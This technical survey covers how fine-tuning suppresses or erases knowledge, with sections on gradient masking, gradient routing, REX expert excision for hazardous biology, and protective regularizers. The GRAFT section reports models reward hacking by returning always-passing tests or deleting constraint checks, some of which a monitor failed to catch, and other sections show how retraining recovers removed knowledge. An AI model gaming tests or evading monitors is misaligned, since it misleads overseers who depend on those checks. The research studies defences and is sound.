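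Activations can drift a long way during fine-tuning without losing information. Suppose a neuron has the values 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs, and fine-tuning changes them to 11, 12 and 13. Each value has moved by 10, although the original values differed by at most 2. The differences between inputs are unchanged, and subtracting 10 restores the old values exactly. CKA between the old and new values is 1, because centering removes the shift.

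Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons, one with a variance of 100 and the other with a variance of 1, and only the second carries a particular fact. If fine-tuning sets the second neuron to zero on every input, the fact is gone from this layer, but CKA is still 100²/(√(100² + 1²) × 100), or about 0.99995. So small drift doesn't necessarily mean that a fact has survived, either, because a general measure mainly reflects whatever varies most, and a single fact accounts for very little of the variation. Kaleem's drift rule made both kinds of error on real networks, rejecting a provable erasure and accepting a suppressed model.

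### The mark that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Part of the drift can be a constant vector that has little to do with the input. Minder and colleagues examined 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word. The models came from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each one, the researchers took 10,000 ordinary web texts, unrelated to the purpose, and averaged the difference between the new and old activations at the middle layer:

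δ(j) = average of [h_new(j) − h_old(j)], for each of the first five tokens j

They then translated δ into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted. For the model with false facts about baking, the top token was "Culinary". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model. When they added a multiple of δ to the activations as the model wrote, its text resembled the fine-tuning data.

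To check that they were not reading too much into these words, Minder and colleagues gave the activation results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases, using at most five prompts to the models. An agent without the activation results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

They favor overfitting as the explanation. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely in every context. They tested this in three models by replacing the part of each activation that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. Performance on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three. On ordinary text it improved in two of them, as if the replacement had restored some of the original model's behavior. The third, a Gemma model,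 had changed so much that replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm.

Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Even one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made a clear difference, although some models then learned the false facts less well. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace. These results limit what we can learn about ordinary post-training from narrowly fine-tuned models. They are another reason for caution about experiments that remove implanted facts or behaviors, because these may come with a strong artificial signal that pretrained knowledge lacks.

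### Old facts that disappear and come back

A constant shift can also hide old knowledge. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. Answers about group A, such as hometowns and employers, came from one half of a list, and answers about group B came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model only on new people, whose answers all came from B's half.

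Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as training continued, although group A never reappeared in the data. It then declined again, slowly and permanently. When the new answers came from both halves of the list, recall of both groups declined steadily without collapsing.

The recovery shows that most of the knowledge had survived the collapse. Palit and colleagues explain what happened by splitting the change in the activation h for each old fact a into two parts:

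h_a(t) − h_a(0) = shared shift(t) + specific drift_a(t)

All questions about hometowns have the same wording, so their activations share a large component. At the start of fine-tuning, every new fact pushes the model toward B's half of the list. Because these pushes are in the same direction, they add up along the shared component and move the activations of the old facts too. The pushes specific to individual people point in different directions and mostly cancel.

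Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer to an old question scores 8, the next-best answer in A's half scores 5, and the best answer in B's half scores 3. A shared shift that adds 6 to every answer in B's half makes the model answer wrongly, because the best answer there now scores 9. The correct answer still scores 3 points above the next-best answer in A's half, and subtracting the shift makes it the top answer again. Palit and colleagues did this with the real scores. When they subtracted the average change from each old fact, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

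The shift shrinks because of normalization, which rescales each activation vector to a fixed length. A large shared component therefore makes the part that identifies a particular person smaller. This does no harm until the model has learned the new facts. The shared component then interferes, so training shrinks it. In a simplified model without normalization, the old facts never came back.

Palit and colleagues found similar behavior in a pretrained language model, with an important exception. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and tracked facts that it had answered correctly beforehand. When the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. The kind of product partly predicts the manufacturer,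 so the shared shift stayed useful and training did not undo it.

Most of the old facts were still there in both cases. The researchers took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and subtracted its largest single component. This restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. The edited model lost some recall of the new facts, but it knew more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new facts, so the edit did more than reverse part of the training. It could not undo the loss from the specific drift, which had kept accumulating. A developer who sees an ability vanish early in fine-tuning therefore can't assume that longer training will suppress it further, since more training may bring the ability back.

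### Fast suppression and slow loss

Enough fine-tuning can destroy an old representation even if nothing in the data requires it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on an artificial language in which each symbol can expand into any of six synonymous pairs of simpler symbols. Four rounds of expansion produce a 16-token text. The fine-tuning data used only three of the six pairs. The model soon stopped producing the other three, but for a long time it still interpreted them correctly when they appeared in its input.

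To measure understanding, Luo and colleagues compared activations within a single model. They took a text x and swapped one expansion for a synonym that fine-tuning had excluded, which gave a second text, Rx, with the same meaning. Their measure is

q = (1/d) × average of [h(x) · h(Rx)]

where h is the vector of d activations, standardized so that identical vectors give an average of 1. A value near 1 means that the model treats the two expansions as equivalent. This is more useful than general drift, because it concerns the one relation that the model needs in order to use the excluded synonyms. The measure stayed close to 1 long after the model had stopped writing them. It began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps, and at about the same time the model became worse at predicting texts that contained them.

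Suppression and the decay of the representation respond differently to the learning rate η. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, makes each step roughly of size η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a weight moves about ηt in t steps. If its sign fluctuates at random, the weight moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates and found that the time to suppression scaled as 1/η, while the time for the representation to decay scaled as 1/η². They also changed the training loss so that it stopped penalizing tokens that were already very improbable. Suppression then leveled off, but the representation decayed on the same schedule as before, so random movement of the weights probably destroyed it.

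This may explain why Jain and colleagues found so little damage at low learning rates. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing an ability takes ten times as many steps and erasing it takes a hundred times as many, so the ability stays hidden but intact for much longer. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned mostly at the pretraining rate, which is higher than usual for fine-tuning. They also delayed or prevented the loss with a penalty that pulled the weights back toward their pretrained values.

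Relearning tests mostly agreed. After suppression but before loss, the model relearned the excluded expansions faster than an untrained network learned them at every level except the lowest. After the longest fine-tuning, it was faster only at the highest level and slower at the other three. By the relearning criterion, the slower relearning at those three levels counts as removal, though the result comes from a single run. However, relearning had already begun to slow while probes could still read the old symbols almost perfectly. Continued training had made the excluded expansions less and less probable, and the model had to undo this first. Slow relearning can therefore reflect deep suppression as well as real loss.

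In natural language the delay can be short. Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. Until then, the model recovered French immediately when French text returned to the training data. English and Turkish gave a similar result. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the same delay appeared only in some cases.

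### Forgetting counted question by question

How much do real post-trained models forget? Average scores are a poor guide, because newly correct answers can cancel out newly wrong ones. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared almost 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of training, on each question in about 100 sets. They counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before and wrongly after. For multiple-choice questions with k options, they subtracted the share that lucky guesses would explain:

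forgotten = (share that went from right to wrong) − [(1 − p)/(k − 1)] × (1 − r)

Here p is the accuracy before training and r is the accuracy after. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both times, but 10% of its answers change from right to wrong. Guessing accounts for 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, so the model has forgotten the answers to 7% of the questions even though its average score is unchanged.

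Instruction tuning made models forget the answers to between 6.7% and 13.0% of all questions, and larger models generally forgot less. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot 8.2% and gained 11.0%, so its average would have shown only an improvement. Forgetting was much higher in some subjects. Llama 3.1 8B had known 79.1% of a group of questions about sports and films, and it forgot 25.3% of the group. OpenMath2, a model trained heavily on mathematics, had the worst overall result. It forgot 28.8% of all questions, more than half of what its predecessor had known. INTELLECT-2 forgot only 1.3% but gained only 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training had hardly changed it.

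These numbers are the best available evidence that ordinary post-training removes some of a model's knowledge, but they count wrong answers, and a model can answer wrongly because the test failed to elicit what it knows. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge this. Models trained on code sometimes put a correct answer inside a program or gave a number where the question asked for a letter. Forgetting also appeared much larger when the researchers tested code models without worked examples in the prompt. Using a second language model to extract the answers reduced the most extreme result but did not change the general pattern. Only a relearning test with held-out facts could show how much of the remaining loss is permanent.

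The same study also provides a check on drift in the weights. Harmon and colleagues measured the size of the total weight change relative to the size of the original weights for several models with 7 billion parameters. Beside the forgetting scores, the figures look like this:

| Model | Relative weight change | Questions known before | Questions forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 87% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
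| OpenThinker3 | about 20% | 62.1% | 8.4% |
| OpenThinker | 1.8% | 62.0% | 12.6% |

Of the three models, the one whose weights changed least forgot the most. Three models with different training data can't establish a general rule, but they do show that the amount of weight change alone doesn't reliably indicate how much a model has lost.

The breadth of the training data was a better guide to how much a model forgot. Models trained to reason on a narrow domain such as code or mathematics generally forgot more than models trained on a mixture. Imitation and reinforcement learning showed no systematic difference. A test of a late constraint therefore needs a comparison run that uses the same data without the constraint, since matching only the number of steps or the distance in the weights is not enough.

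## Freezing weights and masking gradients

Ordinary fine-tuning can change any weight, so it can unintentionally damage an existing ability. Developers can freeze chosen weights to keep them from changing, or mask the gradients of those weights on only some examples. Both methods give exact control over which weights change but much less control over what the model can do, because unchanged weights still store whatever the model learned in them during pretraining.

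### What a mask does to a weight

A gradient mask m has one entry for each weight, usually 0 or 1. The training step becomes

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(m ⊙ g)

where ⊙ multiplies the mask and the gradient entry by entry. Take two weights that both equal 0.800 after pretraining, with a gradient of 0.5 each, a learning rate of 0.01 and the mask (1, 0). After one step the first weight is 0.795 and the second is 0.800. The second will still be 0.800 after a million steps. If it helps to store a fact about chemistry, the mask has protected its share of that fact. Freezing is the special case in which the mask is 0 on every example.

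A mask can also depend on the example. If m_i and g_i are the mask and the gradient for example i, then

w(t+1) = w(t) − η × average of (m_i ⊙ g_i)

Suppose a batch contains one chemistry text and one ordinary text, whose gradients for a certain weight are 0.5 and −0.2. If the developers mask the chemistry text's gradient, the average is −0.1, and a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight from 0.800 to 0.801. The weight still changes, even though the chemistry gradient is masked. Masking can contribute to forgetting because it withholds training that would maintain the model's knowledge of chemistry, while training on other text may gradually overwrite that knowledge. The update rule doesn't guarantee that this will happen, and if the weight also matters for ordinary text, training on ordinary text may even preserve the knowledge.

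An optimizer can move a weight even when its gradient is zero. Many optimizers average the gradient over recent steps, so a weight keeps moving for a while after masking begins. Weight decay also changes the weight, by multiplying it by slightly less than 1 at each step. With a decay coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight loses about 1% of its value in 10,000 steps. Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same proportion, so it can't be used to erase a particular fact, but developers who want a weight to stay exactly fixed have to exclude it from the optimizer.

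The mask applies only to updates. The model still uses the frozen weights as before when it processes text, so any change in the output has to come from the trainable weights. Suppose a tiny network computes y = v × u × x, with u = 2 and v = 3. If developers freeze u and train the network to output 0 for every x, v goes to 0. But u is still 2, so setting v back to 3 restores the original function. A large network has many more ways to cancel a frozen computation later in the network, as in the partly frozen models of Kaleem and of Samanta and colleagues. Freezing the weights that hold an unwanted ability is therefore close to the worst way to remove it.

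### Choosing which weights to mask

Developers more often freeze weights to protect the abilities they want to keep. In one popular method, they locate the components that a skill depends on and train only those, freezing the rest. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method's assumption that the components that matter before training will also matter afterwards.

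They scored each connection between two components by how much the output changed when they interfered with it. They then added up the changes in these scores over the course of training:

circuit distance = Σ |I_after(i→j) − I_before(i→j)|

I(i→j) is the score of the connection from component i to component j. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on tasks such as arithmetic, and recomputed the circuits 20 times in each of 10 passes through the data. The scores of attention components changed much more than those of MLPs. On a task about gender, training replaced many of the critical components even though accuracy was already above 85%. A mask based on the starting weights would have frozen components that the model used for the task after training.

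Circuit distance also grows when many connections change a little, so a large value doesn't show that the old circuit has stopped working. The average induction score, for example, hardly changed under instruction tuning. Still, the result suggests that freezing an ability's present circuit may not stop the ability from growing, since other components remain free to take it over. Chen and colleagues found that circuits for factual knowledge, which depend mostly on MLPs, move less. They suspect that the recipe's reputation comes from tasks of this kind.

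### Deciding in advance where learning goes

Developers can avoid the search by choosing a location before the model learns the skill. This is the idea of gradient routing, a method from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Each training example comes with a mask that determines which parts of the network learn from it. In practice, the researchers usually apply the mask to a layer's output a, which they replace with

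m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals a, so the mask makes no difference to what the model computes on that example. On the way back, however, the gradient through this point shrinks by the factor m. If m is 0, neither this layer nor any earlier one learns from the example along this path. A mask on an activation is thus broader than a mask on the weights of a single layer.

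In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient through only one dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, this dimension was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related tokens, although the mask had never applied to them. The researchers call this effect absorption and suggest that training on the masked examples builds a useful feature in the chosen place, which also reduces the error on related, unmasked examples and so leaves less gradient to build the same feature elsewhere.

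Absorption would be valuable because nobody can label all the harmful text in a large corpus. To test it, the researchers added neurons to a small model and trained it from scratch on children's stories. They directed what it learned from stories about forests and trees into the added neurons, then deleted those neurons. When they labeled only some of the forest stories, this worked better than leaving the labeled stories out of the training data, though the model also got worse at the other stories. When they labeled all of them, leaving them out produced the model that best resisted retraining.

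The method was also tested on virology in a model with 700 million parameters. After deletion, a brief repair and some retraining on virology, the model's loss was higher than at the start by 0.182 on virology text and by 0.032 on ordinary text. However, the retraining used only two virology texts, so it was a very mild attack.

All these models were trained with the mask from the start. So were those in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), whose removable modules resisted fine-tuning better than later unlearning did. Masking is harder with a finished model because, as Cloud and colleagues note, it is difficult to identify the exact part of a trained network that performs a task. Jin and colleagues add that these masks keep knowledge out of the other weights while the model first learns it, so they don't help if the knowledge is already spread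 among those weights. After pretraining, a mask can still block new knowledge, but developers need a way to move the knowledge a model already has before a mask can help with it.

### Keeping a new behavior out of the final model

A mask added after pretraining can still target what a model learns during reinforcement learning. If an answer can score well by cheating, training reinforces the cheating, a problem known as reward hacking. Developers can use a monitor to flag answers that cheat, but monitors miss some of them. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed GRAFT, a method for using such an unreliable monitor.

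In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, received a few numbers and a target, and had to write an arithmetic expression that reached the target and used each number once. It returned its solution along with the code that tested it, and earned the full reward if the solution passed. The model could therefore cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting the check that each number occurs once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor flagged only the tests that always pass.

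GRAFT works as follows:

1. The researchers freeze the whole base model and add two small groups of new neurons to every MLP, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Together these are about 0.7% of the size of the model. Their output is zero at first, so the model starts out unchanged.
2. The model writes answers with both adapters switched on, and the monitor checks each answer.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with a doubled gradient.
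4. At the same time, the retain adapter also trains with the forget adapter switched off, on programming problems that don't allow this cheating.
5. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

The mask on the base model, the retain adapter and the forget adapter is thus (0, 1, 1) for an unflagged answer and (0, 0, 2) for a flagged one. The doubling keeps the total push toward flagged answers about as strong as it would be without a mask. A weaker push would in effect lower the reward for the hacks the monitor detects, giving an advantage to the hacks it misses. The Adam optimizer divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which would cancel the mask's effect on the overall size of the updates. Ward and colleagues therefore computed this estimate from the unmasked gradients.

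The form of the adapters also matters. Ward and colleagues found that adapters made of separate neurons kept the two behaviors further apart than LoRA, a more common kind that adds a small correction to an existing weight matrix. Two LoRA corrections to the same matrix are added together, so every unmasked example pushes both in much the same direction and they become similar.

After a supervised warm-up meant to make it try hacks more consistently, but before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of prompts. When the researchers lowered the reward for flagged answers, the always-passing tests disappeared, but the model learned to delete the constraint check in about 26% of its answers. Developers who relied on the monitor could have concluded that this model didn't cheat. With GRAFT, the model returned always-passing tests in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were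 on. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate of all hacks to 1.6%, averaged over eight training runs. On a version of the game that made cheating impossible, the final model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the base model. Without the mask, both adapters learned from every answer, and deleting the forget adapter left a hack rate of about 22%.

GRAFT did not remove anything that the base model had learned earlier. The base weights never changed, so deleting both adapters would bring back the earlier model exactly, along with its hack rate of 4.7%. The fall from 4.7% to 1.6% must be due to the retain adapter, and it counts as suppression. The much larger effect is prevention, since reinforcement learning would otherwise have added far more cheating. Ward and colleagues also tested the trained models on two other sets of programming problems, where the contrast is clearer:

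| Share of answers that cheat | Before reinforcement learning | Both adapters on | Forget adapter deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| LeetCode, version that allows cheating | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |

On both sets, deletion removed about as much cheating as training had added and left the older tendency to cheat roughly unchanged.

The largest experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded work by other coding models, half of which involved cheating, and labeled one in five of the cheating records. They then tested it on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the base model cheated about 30% of the time and a model trained without the mask about 80%. Because the base model was frozen here too, the difference between 30% and zero is again suppression by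 the retain adapter. This suppression withstood a harder prompt, which many forms of suppression don't. But they trained each method only once, and testing with prompts doesn't show how much of the cheating further training would bring back.

Hacks that the monitor misses update both adapters, so it is unclear why the retain adapter stays clean. Ward and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a model that already earns its reward with always-passing tests gains little from other strategies, so training produces few undetected hacks. This fits the number game, in which the undetected kinds never became common, but it can't explain the imitation experiment, where the data were fixed. The second is that the forget adapter already makes undetected hacks more probable, and an answer that is already probable causes a smaller update. The third is absorption, though the researchers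 consider their evidence for it weak.

GRAFT works only if what the forget adapter learns from the flagged hacks extends to the hacks the monitor misses. In one toy task, a small model did sums and could cheat by adding words such as "indeed", "actually" or "quite" to its answer, which earned extra reward. GRAFT kept the cheating rate close to zero when the monitor detected "indeed" and missed the other words. When the monitor instead detected the other words and missed "indeed", the final model cheated about 60% of the time.

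GRAFT can also fail to teach the intended skill. If the model starts producing only hacks, it has no honest answers to learn from. Some of the useful learning may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. Training the retain adapter separately in step 4 made no significant difference in the number game, but without it performance fell to nearly zero in two of six toy tasks.

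### Moving old knowledge into removable experts

Jin and colleagues addressed the harder problem of removing knowledge already in the pretrained weights. Their method, REX, requires a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they used, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. They applied REX to hazardous biology and, separately, to cybersecurity, and measured the results on WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%.

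The first step for biology is to count how often the router picks each expert on biology text and on general web text:

Δ_i = (frequency on biology text) − (frequency on general text)

In every layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest difference, and developers later remove these copies. REX also scales down the originals, by half in both Qwen3.5 and a second model, Intern-S2. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for biology tokens, but setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability. This scaling changes pretrained weights directly, which no mask can do.

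The model is then trained on both kinds of text, with attention and the other shared parts frozen. The gradient mask allows updates only to the router and the copies on biology text, and only to the router and the original experts on general text. A second mask prevents the router from selecting the copies on general text, so the original experts must process it without them. Two routing losses separate the text further. The first penalizes the router if the copies receive less than 75% of its weight on biology text or more than 2% on general text. The second penalizes it if a copy comes close to being selected on general text.

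The original experts now get no training on biology, and the hope is that their knowledge of it will decay as they train on general text. An example-dependent mask allows this indirect forgetting but can't guarantee it. In the biology run on Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the learning rate of the copies to zero too, so the biology text trained only the router. "Relocation" in that run meant copying some experts, weakening the originals, redirecting biology tokens to the copies and training the originals on other text.

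The developers then cut out the copies, a step called excision. A final cleanup uses RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the activations on biology text toward a random direction, on the remaining experts of a few early layers. Jin and colleagues measured the contribution of most of these steps on Intern-S2:

| Treatment of Intern-S2 | Biology accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.4% |
| Gradient mask only, then excision | 68.4% |
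| Gradient mask and selection mask, then excision | 70.2% |
| Gradient mask and routing losses, then excision | 65.9% |
| Both masks and routing losses, then excision | 64.3% |
| The same, followed by cleanup | 29.6% |
| Cleanup only, on the untreated model | 33.3% |

With the gradient mask alone, the model still answered 68.4% of the biology questions after excision, a drop of 15 points. The mask can't account for that whole drop, because every variant that ends in excision started with copied experts and weakened originals. The complete relocation recipe lowered accuracy to 64.3%. The copies contained something specific to biology, since removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left accuracy at 78.9%. But relocation and excision together removed only about a third of the accuracy above chance, so most of what the model knew was still in the remaining weights.

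The cleanup accounts for most of the final result, and it gives almost the same score without any relocation. The difference is 3.7 points on Intern-S2 and 9.2 points on Qwen3.5, which scores 32.4% after the full method and 41.6% after cleanup alone. These scores alone would hardly justify using the full method.

Jin and colleagues report a more favorable result for Qwen3.5. When they put the copies back into the cleaned model, its accuracy rose from 32.4% to 80.8%, and they conclude that the copies store the biology knowledge. But before the cleanup, removing the copies had lowered accuracy by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. Presumably much of the later gain arises because biology tokens can pass through the copies instead of the experts that the cleanup disrupted. The 18.9-point drop is therefore a safer estimate of what the copies themselves contribute.

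The method also weakens the model in neighboring subjects. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the treated Qwen3.5's score fell from 86.9% to 66.9% in biology and health, and from 81.7% to 79.0% in everything else. A model that had never read about hazardous biology might also be weaker in biology and health, but without such a model to compare against, we can't tell how much of the loss is unnecessary.

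### Cutting before or after fine-tuning

The main argument for REX is that its effect survives further training. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, biology accuracy on Qwen3.5 was still only 42.8% (the case mentioned earlier with a kept share of 0.80). But the result depends on when the developers remove the copies. Jin and colleagues put the copies back after the cleanup, fine-tuned the full model, and only then removed them permanently. During fine-tuning, the router sends tokens related to biology to the copies, so many of the relevant updates are made there and are removed with them. The full model also already answers 80.8% of the questions correctly, so training probably does little to rebuild the same knowledge in the other experts.

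Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies and can't follow this procedure. Jin and colleagues tested something closer to that situation by fine-tuning the model from which they had already cut the copies. Accuracy on Qwen3.5 rose to 63.0%, and the kept share was only (83.2 − 63.0) / (83.2 − 32.4), or about 0.40. The other models show the same difference:

| Biology accuracy | Original | After excision | After cleanup | Fine-tuned with copies, then cut | Cut first, then fine-tuned |
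|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning the cut model brought accuracy back almost exactly to its pre-cleanup level. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid the cleanup but not the excision. In Gemma 4, accuracy stayed well below its pre-cleanup level, so some of the cleanup's effect seems to have survived.

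The excision makes a lasting difference. A Qwen3.5 model that had received only the cleanup reached 78.8% after the same fine-tuning, about 16 points more than the model without the copies. The excision worked better on cybersecurity, although the original model knew less about it. Qwen3.5's accuracy there fell from 57.6% to 28.2% after the excision, and fine-tuning raised it only to 35.9%.

This fine-tuning was also a mild test, because Jin and colleagues had taken the life-science material out of the data. The accuracy that returned is therefore good evidence of suppression. The experiments don't show whether the other 20 points on Qwen3.5 are really gone, because they don't include a relearning test on biology with a control model that was never taught the material. Anyone who wanted the hazardous knowledge back would train on biology text, so a developer who plans to publish the weights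 should treat 63.0% as the minimum accuracy that such a person could recover.

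## Adding a regularizer late in training

A mask decides which weights an example can change. A regularizer leaves all the weights free to change and adds a penalty Ω to the training loss:

total loss = L(w) + αΩ(w)

Here L is the ordinary loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. The effect on a pretrained model depends mainly on where Ω is smallest. If Ω is smallest at the pretrained weights, it keeps the model near them and so preserves what the model learned in pretraining. If it is smallest somewhere else, such as where every weight is zero, it pushes the model away from the pretrained weights from the first step. Weight decay and sparsity penalties do this, so they could in principle remove a computation, although weight decay at the usual fine-tuning settings changes very little.

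### Penalties that protect the pretrained model

The simplest protective penalty is the squared distance from the pretrained weights w0:

Ω(w) = ½ Σ (w_i − w0_i)²

The gradient of a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights is proportional to w_i − w0_i for each weight, so it is zero at the start and grows as the weight moves away. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended this penalty for fine-tuning image classifiers. They argued that ordinary weight decay makes little sense in fine-tuning because it pulls the weights toward zero, when the pretrained values are a better guide. In their tests, penalties centered on the pretrained weights outperformed both weight decay and freezing the early layers. They also tried penalizing absolute differences instead of squares, which keeps the pull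 just as strong near the starting point, so some weights stay exactly at their pretrained values, as if frozen.

Plain distance treats all weights alike, although a model depends heavily on some and hardly at all on others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, multiplies each squared difference by a measure of the weight's importance:

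Ω(w) = ½ Σ F_i (w_i − w0_i)²

F_i, the Fisher information of weight i, measures how much a small change in that weight would change the model's outputs. To estimate it, the developer runs the trained model on data from the old task and averages the squared slope of the log-probability of its outputs with respect to the weight. The penalty comes from treating the old data as evidence about what the weights should be. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate this evidence with a bell curve for each weight, centered on the old value and narrower where F_i is large. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that curve, apart from a constant.

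Suppose α is 1 and a new task pushes two weights, both starting at 0.800, downward with a constant gradient of 0.5. Each weight stops where the penalty balances this gradient, at 0.800 − 0.5/F. The weight with F = 10 stops at 0.750, and the weight with F = 1 stops at 0.300.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then trained it on a second task, the same digits with their pixels shuffled. Without a penalty, the network forgot the first task. With an equal penalty on changing any weight, it remembered more of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it remembered the first task and learned the second. In a harder test on sets of ten video games, an agent trained without EWC never managed to play more than one game at a time, while an agent with EWC learned several.

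A third protective penalty compares outputs instead of weights. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before fine-tuning:

Ω(w) = average over inputs x of Σ_y p_w(y|x) log[p_w(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)]

where p(y|x) is the probability of output y given input x. Developers often use this penalty in reinforcement learning to keep a model's text close to what it wrote before. It is a close relative of EWC. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, give the approximation that connects them: for a small change δ in the weights, the divergence is proportional to δ·Fδ, where F is the full matrix of Fisher information. EWC keeps only the diagonal of that matrix.

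All three penalties protect unwanted abilities along with useful ones. Suppose the reference model gives a hazardous answer a probability of 0.9 and the developers want 0.01. If we count all other answers as one, the KL divergence between the two models on that question is about 2.2, and training has to overcome this penalty wherever the developers apply it. The KL penalty also doesn't favor erasing a fact over overriding it in a late layer, and a penalty on distance may favor overriding. For example, suppose erasing a fact takes a change of 0.01 in each of 1,000 weights, which is a squared distance of 0.1, while overriding it takes a change of 0.05 in each of 10 weights, which is a squared distance of 0.025.

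In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the pull toward the pretrained weights protected representations that fine-tuning no longer used. A developer can make EWC more selective by estimating F only on text whose knowledge the model should keep. Weights that serve only the unwanted ability then have a small F and can change easily. But the penalty doesn't change them itself, so the developer still needs another method, such as an unlearning loss.

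### How much weight decay takes away

Weight decay corresponds to the penalty ½ Σ w_i². Most language models train with AdamW, an optimizer that applies the decay separately from the gradient:

w(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)w(t) − ηu(t)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the decay coefficient and u is the gradient after Adam's rescaling. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), λ is typically 0.1 in language-model training.

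Call a weight unsupported if the current data give no reason to keep it, so that u is zero. After T steps it retains a share (1 − ηλ)^T of its size, or about e^(−ηλT). The learning rate matters as much as the decay coefficient:

| Learning rate | Decay coefficient | Steps | Share of the weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.00001 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 500,000 | 61% |
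| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 500,000 | 0.00003% |

The first row is a typical fine-tuning run, and the last is closer to pretraining, with the learning rate held constant. If the rate instead fell steadily to zero, its average would halve, but still only 0.06% of the weight would remain. At the fine-tuning rate with the usual decay, an unsupported weight would take about 4.6 million steps to shrink to 1% of its size. Adding ordinary weight decay to a short fine-tuning run should therefore remove almost nothing by itself.

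Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, describe AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates, in which older updates count for less. The average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 33,000 steps at the pretraining learning rate in the table and a million at the fine-tuning rate.

When the learning rate changes during training, the share left is the product of (1 − η_t λ) over all the steps. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues calculated this for real training runs in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). In the open model OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of pretraining had decayed to almost nothing by the end. The same was true of the first 10% in Llama 3 405B, assuming its developers used a weight decay of 0.1.

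These models did not lose everything they learned early. Induction heads form early in pretraining and still work in finished models of this size. The updates that first built them may have decayed, but copying keeps lowering the loss on ordinary text, so later updates renew the circuit. Bordt and colleagues also point out that early data still affect the final weights indirectly, by changing the path that training takes. Weight decay thus removes what the training data no longer reinforce, but the data keep reinforcing the weights that a hazardous ability shares with useful ones.

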